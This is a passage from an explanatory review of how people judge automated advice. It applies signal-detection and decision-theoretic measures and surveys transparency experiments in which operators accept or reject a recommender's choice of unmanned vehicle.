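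Estimating d′ reliably also requires enough wrong recommendations. If B had accepted 9 wrong recommendations instead of 8, B's d′ would have been 1.41 instead of 1.53. A system that is right 98 percent of the time can be expected to make about 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000. It may therefore take a long time to measure how well operators judge a highly reliable tool's advice in real operations.

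### Is trust in a single recommendation just judgement?

Lee and See's idea of temporal specificity suggests an objection to this distinction. If trust can change with a system's capability from moment to moment, it can presumably also change from one recommendation to the next. An operator who trusted the planner exactly when it was right would make no mistakes, and it is hard to see what judgement would add.

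Even a much cruder version of specific trust can work well. Suppose the planner makes 70 of its 100 recommendations in clear weather, and 68 of these are right. It makes the other 30 in storms, and only 12 of those are right. Without examining any routes, an operator who trusts the planner in clear weather and never in storms accepts 68 right recommendations and rejects 18 wrong ones. That makes 86 correct decisions, two more than B, with a d′ of about 2.3.

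This operator succeeds because they look at the weather, which is a fact about the case. An operator's trust can rise and fall with the quality of the advice only if they use information of this kind. For example, another operator might distrust the planner for an hour after every bad recommendation. If the planner's errors are unrelated to one another, the second operator's trust varies from case to case, but they reject right and wrong advice at the same rate, so their d′ is 0.

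Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish random errors, which have no pattern that people can identify, from systematic ones. If all of a system's errors are random, the best policy is to always follow it if it performs better than the person on average, and never follow it if it performs worse. The person can then rely only on general trust, based on the system's record. If some errors are systematic, people may be able to recognise them and do better by evaluating each case.

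But whether errors look random depends partly on what the operator can see. If a tool has no data about closed airspace, its errors seem random to an operator who sees only its display, but an operator with a current map can see the pattern.

An operator whose trust depends on the weather still treats all recommendations made in the same weather alike, so the operator in the example rejects 12 good routes along with the 18 bad ones. In the drone example with the small storm, drone A was still the better choice by 50 points to 48, even though the planner had ignored the weather. An operator who knows only that the planner does badly in storms would have reason to reject that good recommendation too. To see that it is right, the operator has to estimate the detour and compare the drones again.

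The objection is still partly correct, because trust and judgement draw on some of the same information. Lee and See say that trust can rest on a system's performance (what it does and has done), its process (how it works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation) or its purpose (why its designers built it). An operator who discovers that the scoring rule ignores storms has learned something about process, which lowers their trust and also helps them judge the next route.

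Judging a recommendation can also produce trust. An operator who has checked a route and found it sound expects it to succeed, and that expectation fits Lee and See's definition of trust. If a researcher asked this operator and one who had checked nothing to rate their trust, both might answer 6 out of 7, holding the same attitude for different reasons. The operator who checked still had to trust something, in this case the weather service.

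An experimenter can test whether an operator is judging the recommendation or trusting the system by changing the case while keeping the system's track record the same. If a large storm moves onto the recommended route and the operator still accepts the route, they were probably relying on the track record.

### Comparing decisions before and after advice

People who accept most of the right advice and reject much of the wrong advice get a high d′, but they may simply have known the answer and not judged the advice at all. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice, then let them revise their decision.

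They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ. If both are the same and the person sticks to them, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. The cases that remain lead to four outcomes, from which the researchers calculate two scores:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance).

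The table applies this to operator B and a new operator, D, in a task where each case has only two possible answers. D ignores the advice completely.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Outcome | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 8 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 12 | 12 |
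| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance | 3 | 0 |
| Same as the advice | Right or wrong | Unchanged | Not counted | 65 | 80 |

Operators B and D both end up with the right answer in 84 cases. Both also accept 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so their d′ is the same. But they differ on the new scores. B has a relative AI reliance of 12/20 = 0.6 and a relative self-reliance of 12/15 = 0.8, while D scores 0/8 = 0 and 12/12 = 1 because D never changed an answer.

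According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), both scores would ideally be 1. In practice, one may rise as the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw explanations based only on features, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. They may have become more willing to accept advice in general without getting better at telling which advice was right.

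Signal detection can check for this, because relative AI reliance is a hit rate for cases of disagreement, and 1 minus relative self-reliance is a false acceptance rate. For B, these rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about +0.3. Over all 100 cases B leans towards accepting advice, but when the planner disagrees with B's first answer, B leans towards keeping that answer. Researchers who report a "response bias" therefore need to state which cases it covers.

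Berger and colleagues applied this approach to ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34 percent of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Put into the formulas, these pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.4, which means people could barely tell right advice from wrong, and a c of about +0.6, which means they mostly kept their own answers.

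The researchers also simulated having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle each disagreement. That person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the cases where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.5, hardly better than before, but a c of about −0.3. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Berger and colleagues attribute the difference to people's poor discrimination and their reluctance to take advice. By this rough calculation, the greater willingness to side with the AI accounts for most of the gain. It improved accuracy because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, but it also led to more of the AI's errors being accepted.

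The scores from Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. B has 5 of these cases and D has 8. They may be the most dangerous, since an operator who has overlooked the storm has little reason to look again when the planner proposes the same route. An alternative scheme by Cabitza and colleagues also classifies these cases, but only two studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used it.

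Asking for a first decision also limits where researchers can use the scores. A controller with 60 seconds left can't enter an answer, read the advisory and then answer again. And deciding first may change how people respond to the advice.

### Comparing decisions with a rational benchmark

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask how well a perfectly rational person could have done with the same information. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer. B adopts it in 15 of 35 disagreements, or 43 percent.

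The method starts from a baseline R₀, the number of correct decisions from always following the AI or always keeping one's own first answer, whichever is higher. For B, these strategies would give 80 and 75 correct decisions, so R₀ is 80. The benchmark R is the number of correct decisions a rational person would make by choosing between the two answers in each case. If the information were good enough to settle every disagreement, R would be 95, because in the remaining five cases both answers are wrong.

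Guo and colleagues then calculate Rₘ, the best result for a rational person who must adopt the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person did. With 15 adoptions, this rational person would choose 15 of the 20 disagreements in which the AI is right, and would reach 90 correct decisions overall. If P is the real person's result, here 84, the shortfall has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀) = (95 − 90)/15 = 0.33

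discrimination loss = (Rₘ − P)/(R − R₀) = (90 − 84)/15 = 0.40.

B loses five correct decisions by adopting the AI's answer too rarely, and six by adopting it in the wrong cases.

This division changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did adopt the AI's answers more often than the benchmark, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from adopting answers in the wrong cases. Persuading these people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, and the researchers suggest explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail.

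They also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw both together, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Deciding first therefore helped them rely on the AI about as often as they should, but did not help them pick the right cases in which to rely on it.

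The method can also account for how serious each mistake is. A simple count treats choosing the wrong drone as one error whether the scores are 50 and 48 or 50 and 10, although the second mistake is much more serious.

The benchmark can be too demanding because it assumes that the available information could have settled the disagreements. In B's case, there may have been no visible sign of some of the planner's errors. To address this, Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together, and they report that their conclusions held. Their method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's. That assumption fails when a controller plans a 25-degree turn, receives advice to turn 15 degrees and settles on 20.

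Many other measures judge reliance by the outcome. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition: people rely appropriately if they agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. If researchers judge the advice by how the flight ends, a pilot who follows a sound recommendation to divert but fails to land would count as having relied on it too much. According to Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld argue for judging the strategy instead, by comparing how well the person and the AI could each be expected to do, and the pilot decided well by that standard.

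All these measures require knowing which answer was right or how good each option was. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Someone who asks whether to move closer to an ailing parent can weigh the reasons for a recommendation well or badly, but a researcher would have no correct answers from which to calculate d′.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to experienced operators. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and about half of the studies list this as a limitation. A person who judges hotel reviews for a small payment has less knowledge to check the advice against than a controller in a familiar sector, and less to lose if the advice is wrong.

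## Does showing the system's reasoning help people tell good advice from bad?

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a computer recommends one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission and a person then chooses between them. The experimenters decide beforehand which recommendations will be wrong, so they can count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. They also vary how much of the computer's reasoning people see. People who see more of it usually accept more of the right advice, but only a few experiments have found that they also reject more of the wrong advice.

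### The vehicle-selection task

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments with nearly the same task. The screen shows a map with a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle has figures for travel time, fuel consumption and discoverability (how easily outsiders could detect it). Lower is better for all three, but the importance of each measure varies between missions. In one mission, for example, travel time counts for 20 percent and the other two for 40 percent each.

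Symbols on the map mark conditions such as thunderstorms. A condition affects a vehicle only if its symbol lies on that vehicle's path, and a label beside the symbol shows which of the vehicle's numbers change and by how much. Participants can therefore work out the better vehicle without any advice. They practise this on 20 missions before using the software, called the Recommender.

The Recommender presents the vehicle it recommends as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Participants accept its advice by choosing Plan A or reject it by choosing Plan B. When the advice is wrong, the Recommender has left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, for example by counting 10 minutes for a storm that adds 14. Some of its mistakes are too small to make it recommend the wrong vehicle, as with the small storm in the drone example. The researchers included these mistakes so that participants would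 not reject the advice as soon as they saw an error.

The experiments compare displays with different levels of transparency, which correspond roughly to the levels of the SAT model.

| Transparency | What participants see of the Recommender's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Low | How much weight it gave to travel time, discoverability and fuel |
| Medium | The weights, which vehicle it rated better on each number, and its final scores as bars |
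| High | All of this, plus the conditions it took into account and how much it added or subtracted for each |

With high transparency, participants can compare the symbols above the bars with the symbols on the map. If a symbol is missing from the bars, the Recommender has left out that condition, and if the numbers differ, it has miscalculated. With medium transparency, participants have to do the sum themselves to spot a wrong bar. After each mission, they learn whether the advice and their own choice were right.

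### Early results pointed in both directions

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes an experiment with a similar choice between two plans, published by Mercado and colleagues in 2016. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles and could follow the software's Plan A or choose Plan B. One display showed only the plan. Another added the reasons for the plan, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, as text and as a diagram. The most detailed display also showed uncertainties, such as whether fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

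The table shows how often participants made the right decision. Its last two columns give sensitivity and response bias, calculated from these percentages.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | −0.2 |

In this experiment, showing the reasoning helped people tell good advice from bad. Their sensitivity to the difference more than doubled between the simplest and the most detailed display, while their overall tendency to accept advice changed little. The reasons helped people judge both good and bad advice. Information about uncertainty helped mostly with bad advice, and Bhaskara suggests that it encouraged people to question the recommendation. People did not take measurably longer to decide, nor did they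 report a higher workload.

One detail of the design matters for the later results. The recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information that supported them was always accurate.

Bhaskara also describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy and an agent suggested route changes. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog on the original route, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when it gave none, and rejected right ones about as often. This benefit disappeared when the display also showed how old the fog report was. Wright and colleagues thought that this information made the situation more ambiguous, even though a report's age should help someone decide whether it still applies.

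In 2021, Bhaskara and a larger team published an experiment on managing several unmanned vehicles. Its results contradicted Mercado's. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), greater transparency in the 2021 experiment led people to agree with the advice more often and reject less of the wrong advice. It also reduced their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad.

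### Better understanding without more trust

Someone can choose the right vehicle without understanding why it is right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) therefore asked 193 people, mostly students, to choose a vehicle for each of 120 missions and to decide each time whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

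The researchers counted a hit only if both answers were right. A participant who accepted the better vehicle but did not notice that the Recommender had overlooked a storm did not score a hit. A correct rejection required only that the participant choose Plan B when Plan A was wrong.

Each participant saw either the medium or the high level of transparency. The Recommender was reliable, meaning in this study that its information was accurate and its advice right, on either 65 or 90 percent of missions. Participants did not learn the exact figure, but the instructions described the system as "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable".

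| Outcome | Medium to high transparency | Low to high reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | .88 to .94 | .88 to .93 |
| Correct rejections | No significant change | No significant change |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | No significant change | 2.30 to 3.14 |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | 17.2 to 14.3 seconds |
| Perceived workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 to 53.0 | No significant change |

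People who saw more of the Recommender's reasoning made more correct decisions and more correct judgements about the information, but their trust in the system hardly differed. Transparency therefore does not seem to work only by increasing trust. A better track record did increase trust, by more than 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An operator can thus understand individual recommendations better without trusting the system more.

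The separation is incomplete, because higher reliability also raised the hit rate. The increase is partly arithmetic. When the information is accurate on 90 percent of 120 missions, a participant who always answers "accurate information, Plan A" gets at least 108 hits, or 90 percent, without looking at anything. The real participants in the high-reliability groups were clearly looking, because they rejected about two-thirds of the wrong advice, and someone who always gave that answer would have rejected none. Still, a high hit rate alone is weak evidence of understanding when the system is nearly always right. Most of the benefit of transparency came with the less reliable Recommender, where always giving the same answer would have scored much lower.

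The strict definition of a hit also makes the improvement harder to interpret. People with medium transparency had to recalculate a score to check whether it was accurate, while people with high transparency could compare symbols and numbers. Part of the rise from .88 to .94 may therefore come from better answers about the information, even if people did not reject correct advice any less often.

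Participants rated their trust in the Recommender as a whole, and only once, at the end, so the questionnaire could not detect whether their trust changed from one mission to the next. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that high transparency helped people make such adjustments, but a simpler explanation is that people judged the missions better.

### More right advice accepted, no more wrong advice rejected

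Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's 2024 experiment used the ordinary definition of a hit, so it shows directly whether people accepted more right advice. The 131 undergraduates who took part each completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency, and the order varied between participants. They had up to 25 seconds per mission, and the Recommender was right 75 percent of the time. About half also saw a label showing the Recommender's confidence in each recommendation, but the label had no overall effect. The figures below are for the 64 people who saw no label.

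| Outcome | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | .85 | .91 |
| Wrong advice rejected | .72 | .73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | About 82% | About 87% |

The last row uses the earlier formula for the share of correct decisions. With low transparency, for example, 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.72 is about 0.82. With either display, participants were correct more often than the 75 percent of the time they would have been by always accepting the advice.

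In 100 missions, the number of right recommendations that people turned down fell from about 11 to 7, while the number of wrong ones they accepted stayed at about 7. Almost all the gain in accuracy therefore came from people rejecting less good advice.

The improvement in hit rate was fairly large, with a Cohen's d of 0.70, compared with 0.39 for sensitivity and 0.34 for trust. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. It is unrelated to d′, despite the similar symbol.

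#### How sensitivity can rise while correct rejections stay the same

People became better at telling right advice from wrong but rejected no more of the wrong advice, because they also became more inclined to accept advice overall. The gain in sensitivity increased correct rejections, but this bias towards acceptance cancelled out the increase.

By a rough calculation from the group averages, people would have accepted about 89 percent of the right advice and rejected about 77 percent of the wrong advice if their sensitivity had improved as it did but their bias had stayed the same. Their greater willingness to agree raised the first figure to 91 percent and lowered the second to 73 percent. In 100 missions, that means accepting about 1.8 more right recommendations and 1.1 more wrong ones.

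As with operator B, whether this shift is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. Here, the shift makes the result worse if accepting the wrong vehicle does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting the right one, which is easy to imagine on a real military mission.

Trust rose in this experiment but not in Gegoff's. The two studies compared different displays, and the step from low to high transparency is larger than the step from medium to high. Participants in the later study also used and rated both displays, which makes small differences easier to detect. Transparency can therefore raise trust, but Gegoff's results show that it can also improve decisions without raising trust.

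#### Did the advice help at all?

During their 20 practice missions, before they received any advice, the same 64 people chose the right vehicle 84 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent with low-transparency advice and 87 percent with high-transparency advice.

If people had ignored the Recommender and kept choosing correctly 84 percent of the time, they would have agreed with about 84 percent of its right advice and disagreed with about 84 percent of its wrong advice. With low transparency, they agreed with 85 percent of the right advice and disagreed with 72 percent of the wrong advice, so the advice appears to have misled people when it was wrong and barely helped them when it was right. High transparency raised agreement with right advice to 91 percent, but people still disagreed with only 73 percent of wrong advice, well below the 84 percent they might have achieved alone.

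This is not a controlled comparison. There were only 20 practice missions, and they always came first, when people had the least experience. The missions with wrong advice may also have been harder than average, because each contained a condition large enough to change which vehicle was better. People took about 14 seconds per mission without advice, so the Recommender may at least have saved them time. A fair test would have people work with and without a recommendation in a random order. Gegoff's group later ran an experiment that removed the recommendation.

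### Letting people choose how much to see

People who ask to see the reasoning might read it more carefully than people who get it automatically. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), which reports two experiments with a Recommender that was right 80 percent of the time. In some missions the software set the level of transparency, and in others participants could choose between low and high.

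In the first experiment, 73 students saw each mission's weights and conditions for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose a level of transparency. They chose high transparency for 39 percent of missions, although it was free and took no extra time. Twelve students never chose it and four always did. They tended to choose it for missions that looked hard, rating these 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for missions where they chose low transparency. They did not choose it significantly more often when a wrong choice would cost them more of their bonus.

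Letting people choose the level of transparency did not measurably help them judge the advice. They accepted 91 percent of the right advice when they could choose, 92 percent when the software always showed high transparency, and 88 percent when it always showed low. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Response bias did, going from −0.30 with low transparency to −0.48 with high, which means that seeing more of the reasoning made people more willing to agree.

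The researchers suspected that their design had hidden a real benefit. The six-second preview may have given people some of the information they would otherwise have taken from the display, and the software presented low- and high-transparency missions in random order, which may have kept people from settling into a method. In the second experiment, with 88 new students, they removed the preview and presented each transparency level in its own block.

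Participants chose high transparency for 43 percent of missions, and again choosing made them no more accurate than having high transparency for every mission. High transparency again increased hits and left correct rejections unchanged. Its overall effect on sensitivity fell just short of statistical significance. Among people in their first block, sensitivity was about the same with either display, but among people in their third and last block, it was clearly higher with high transparency. Participants apparently needed practice before they could use the extra information.

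People looked at the reasoning more on missions they found hard, which is a sensible way to save effort, so it isn't clear that they looked at it too seldom. Those missions were probably harder, so the researchers could not tell whether the reasoning improved decisions when people chose to see it.

### Results across many experiments

Because these two experiments did not clearly replicate the earlier gain in sensitivity, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues combined them with four of their group's previous experiments on the same task, giving more weight to those with more precise results. On average, high transparency increased hits, sensitivity and trust, made correct decisions faster and reduced workload. It also made people more inclined to agree with the advice, and it did not significantly increase correct rejections.

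Three wider reviews also cover other tasks: Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), and a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023). Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) summarised them as indicating that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing their decisions or increasing their workload. But "accurate use" usually covers both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. If a system is right 75 percent of the time, an improvement in accepting right advice adds three times as much to overall accuracy as an equal improvement in rejecting wrong advice. A review can therefore report a gain in accuracy even if people accept just as much bad advice as before.

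### Why did people not reject more wrong advice?

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Mercado's result. The 131 participants in the 2024 experiment each received 50 wrong recommendations, or 6,550 in all, and the share they rejected changed by about one percentage point. The experiment could have missed an improvement of a point or two, but not one as large as Mercado's.

Lack of time doesn't explain it either. With high transparency, participants took about 11 of the 25 seconds available to make correct decisions in the 2024 experiment, and under 14 of the 60 seconds in Gegoff's. Most could have spent longer checking.

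People may have noticed the mistakes but found it too hard to work out whether they mattered, though this would not fully explain their performance. Suppose someone in the 2024 experiment found every mistake on the high-transparency display and rejected the advice whenever there was one. In 100 missions, the Recommender gives wrong advice 25 times, always with a visible mistake, and right advice 75 times, with a harmless mistake in about 7.5 of those cases. This person would reject all 25 wrong recommendations and accept 67.5 of the 75 right ones, for an accuracy of 92.5 percent.

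| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with high transparency | 91% | 73% | About 87% |
| Rejecting whenever there is a mistake | 90% | 100% | 92.5% |

So participants could have done better just by finding the mistakes and rejecting the advice, without weighing the mistakes up. In more than a quarter of the cases with wrong advice, they either missed the mistake or saw it and wrongly thought it harmless, but the experiment did not record which.

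Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants did not examine the display closely enough, especially when the Recommender had usually been right. The participants' fast decisions fit this account, but a clear display also takes less time to read, so they may have decided quickly without being careless. The researchers could not distinguish people who ignored the information from people who looked at it and misunderstood it, and they propose using eye tracking to do so.

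The display's content may be part of the problem because it reproduces the Recommender's own calculation, including any errors. When the calculation is wrong, the shorter bar, the label "Better" and the green outline may all end up on the wrong vehicle. People can see that something is wrong if they compare the numbers with the map, but those who look only at the bars and labels find support for Plan A whether the advice is right or wrong.

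This could explain why Mercado's participants rejected more wrong advice. The information supporting the recommendations was always accurate, so people could use it without checking it against another source. In the Western Australian task, the only difficulty was checking the information. The two tasks differ in other ways too, and much of the improvement in Mercado's experiment came from the notes about uncertainty, which gave people a reason to doubt the advice. A direct test would use one task and vary only whether the displayed information was accurate.

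Operators can also confirm right advice more easily than they can discover that advice is wrong. When the map and the bars agree, they can accept the recommendation with some confidence after a quick look. When the Recommender has overlooked a condition, the only sign is a missing symbol, which is as easy to overlook as the weather that the drone planner left out. A display that marked every difference between the map and the calculation would solve this, but software that could find those differences could also correct the recommendation. Designers can therefore offer such a display only for facts that the system has but did not use.

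### Experts and real tasks

Students who learned the task an hour earlier may use transparency differently from professionals. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite studies of experts in fields such as nuclear power plant control and ship navigation, which generally found better performance with more transparency. But experts in such studies often supervise automation and step in when necessary, so the results don't show how well they judge individual recommendations.

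The same problem limits a study of 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues describe the study in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (November 2025). The aviators had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel tanks, all at once. When their estimated workload became too high, the automation took over one of these tasks or suggested doing so. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered the automation.

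Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, reduced situation awareness, and did not raise trust. They recommend hiding such information by default during demanding phases of flight. If they are right, information that helps students with one task could burden pilots who have four tasks.

However, the study's averages don't consistently support this conclusion. Aviators rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 both with and without the panel. With the panel, they scored lower on questions about their understanding of the situation but much higher on questions about what would happen next, although the report's text states the opposite. Multitasking scores also appear better with the panel, but the text again reports that it made performance worse. The aviators did not have to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so the study can't show whether transparency would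 have helped them do so.

The vehicle task simplifies real decisions in ways that affect the results. With only two vehicles, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, whereas a controller who rejects a bad turn still has to find a good one. The Recommender made only the kinds of mistakes that the researchers had planned and explained to participants in advance, but a system can also fail in ways that nobody has warned its operators about. Participants also found out after every mission whether they had been right, and operators seldom get such prompt feedback.

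Other features of the task probably made it harder than real work. Participants lacked the experience with the vehicles and terrain that might have made a wrong recommendation look odd immediately, and they were still improving when the experiments ended. They also had little reason to care about the outcome beyond their bonus. On the other hand, most of them had no other task to do at the same time. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report that in their group's earlier experiments, transparency did not make up for the errors people made when they had a second task or very little time.

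The map also gave every participant complete and correct information to check the Recommender against. Even so, they accepted more than a quarter of its wrong advice.

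## Why do people check advice less when it is usually right?

Checking a recommendation takes time and effort, and when a system is nearly always right, most checks find no error. In models of how people supervise machines, people are therefore more likely to look at a piece of information if they expect to gain from it, and less likely if it takes more time or effort to obtain. Gegoff and colleagues trace this expected-value account to engineering models of monitoring and later computational models of visual attention.

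The account predicts that people who work with a reliable system will check less, accept more advice and decide faster, but miss more of its rare mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues cite an experiment that found this pattern with a simulated swarm of unmanned vehicles. When the system was right 90 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, participants more often accepted its advice without checking it and also accepted more of its wrong advice.

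Some theorists argue that checking a reliable system less is a sensible adaptation. Whether they are right depends on how good the check is and how much harm each kind of error does.

### When a check does more harm than good

Suppose an operator chooses between two options and switches to the other one whenever a check flags the system's recommendation. The check flags 70 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of right ones. If the system is 65 percent reliable, 35 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. The operator accepts 10.5 of these and rejects 3.25 of the 65 right ones, so checking reduces the errors from 35 to about 14.

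| Reliability | Errors without checking | Wrong advice missed | Right advice rejected | Errors with checking | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | 10.5 | 3.25 | About 14 | 88% |
| 90% | 10 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 61% |
| 97% | 3 | 0.9 | 4.85 | About 6 | 30% |

The check is equally good in all three rows, but at 97 percent reliability it doubles the number of errors, because so little of the advice is wrong that most flags are false alarms.

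With r for reliability, h for the share of right advice accepted and q for the share of wrong advice rejected, the earlier condition for judging each case was (1 − r)q > r(1 − h). The two sides are equal at the break-even reliability

r* = q / (q + 1 − h) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05) = 0.93.

If the advice is right more than about 93 percent of the time, this operator would make fewer errors by accepting all of it. But the operator can take a second look at flagged advice before rejecting it. If that second look clears four out of five of the right recommendations that were flagged, and none of the wrong ones, the operator rejects only 1 percent of right advice. The break-even point then rises to 0.70/0.71, or almost 99 percent. The drone operator's recalculation for the small storm was a second look of this kind.

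#### Unequal harm and the cost of checking

Let m be the harm of accepting a wrong recommendation divided by the harm of rejecting a right one. Let k be the cost of one check, measured in the same unit, the harm of one needless rejection. Checking is then worthwhile if

(1 − r)qm > r(1 − h) + k,

which gives a break-even reliability of

r* = (qm − k) / (qm + 1 − h).

| Harm of accepting wrong advice (m) | Cost of a check (k) | Break-even reliability |
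|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 10 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 97.9% |

If accepting a bad turn does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, a controller still has reason to check a tool that is right 97 percent of the time, even though checking will increase the total number of errors. For someone judging hotel reviews, the two kinds of error matter about equally, so they may have good reason to stop checking even a much less reliable tool.

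An operator can also check selectively. In the earlier weather example, the planner was right in 68 of 70 clear-weather cases but only 12 of 30 storm cases. With the same check as above, an operator who checks all 100 cases makes 10 errors, while one who checks only the 30 storm cases makes 8. If operators know where a system tends to fail, checking less often can therefore improve their decisions.

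#### What operators have to guess

Operators have to estimate these quantities, and experience can mislead them. A system that is right 90 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of giving 20 right recommendations in a row. An operator who has just seen such a run could easily think the system is 99 percent reliable.

An operator who stops checking will miss any mistakes that the outcomes don't reveal. The system's record will then look better than it is, and checking will seem even less worthwhile. Participants in the vehicle experiments had some protection against this because they received feedback after each mission.

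Operators also have to judge their own ability. Gegoff and colleagues note that people rely on automation more when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Operators may skip worthwhile checks if they underestimate their ability, or reject good advice if they overestimate it.

### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers often attribute missed mistakes to complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, or to automation bias, which means relying too much on its output. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias can also affect someone who has only one task and is looking straight at the recommendation.

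In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish automation bias from complacency by how the automation first fails after a long run of working correctly. Operators show automation bias when they follow wrong advice, and complacency when they miss a problem the automation failed to flag. For example, an operator who accepts a recommended drone route through a storm shows automation bias. If the software is supposed to warn of storms but doesn't, an operator who doesn't notice the storm on the map is complacent.

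Both terms imply that the person was wrong to rely on the system, but the expected-value account does not. In the example with 97 percent reliability, an operator who never checks accepts three wrong recommendations but still makes only about half as many errors as one who checks everything. To establish complacency, a critic would have to show that the operator checked less often than the likely errors and their consequences justified, and the three errors alone don't show that.

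The same behaviour can fit both descriptions. When an operator has other tasks, checking the automation takes time away from them. The expected-value account therefore also predicts that people will monitor automation less when they are busy, which is when the review finds complacency.

People who weigh whether checking is worth the effort should look more carefully when a mistake would matter more, while people who simply defer to the system would not. Varying the stakes is therefore one way to tell them apart. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let participants choose how much of the system's reasoning to see, the participants' choices depended on how hard the mission looked, but not significantly on how much of their bonus was at stake. People seem to respond more to how likely they are to need the information than to how much depends on it, though the bonus may have been too small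 to matter to them.

### How reliability changed people's decisions

Gegoff and colleagues expected transparency to help people see that an unreliable system's advice was sometimes right and that a reliable system's advice was sometimes wrong. The results supported only the first prediction. With medium transparency, people had fewer hits when the Recommender was less reliable, but with high transparency their hit rate did not depend significantly on its reliability.

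With high transparency, people rejected 76 percent of the wrong advice when the Recommender was 65 percent reliable, but only 65 percent when it was 90 percent reliable. With medium transparency, people rejected 67 percent of the more reliable Recommender's wrong advice, so the extra information that came with high transparency did not help people catch its mistakes.

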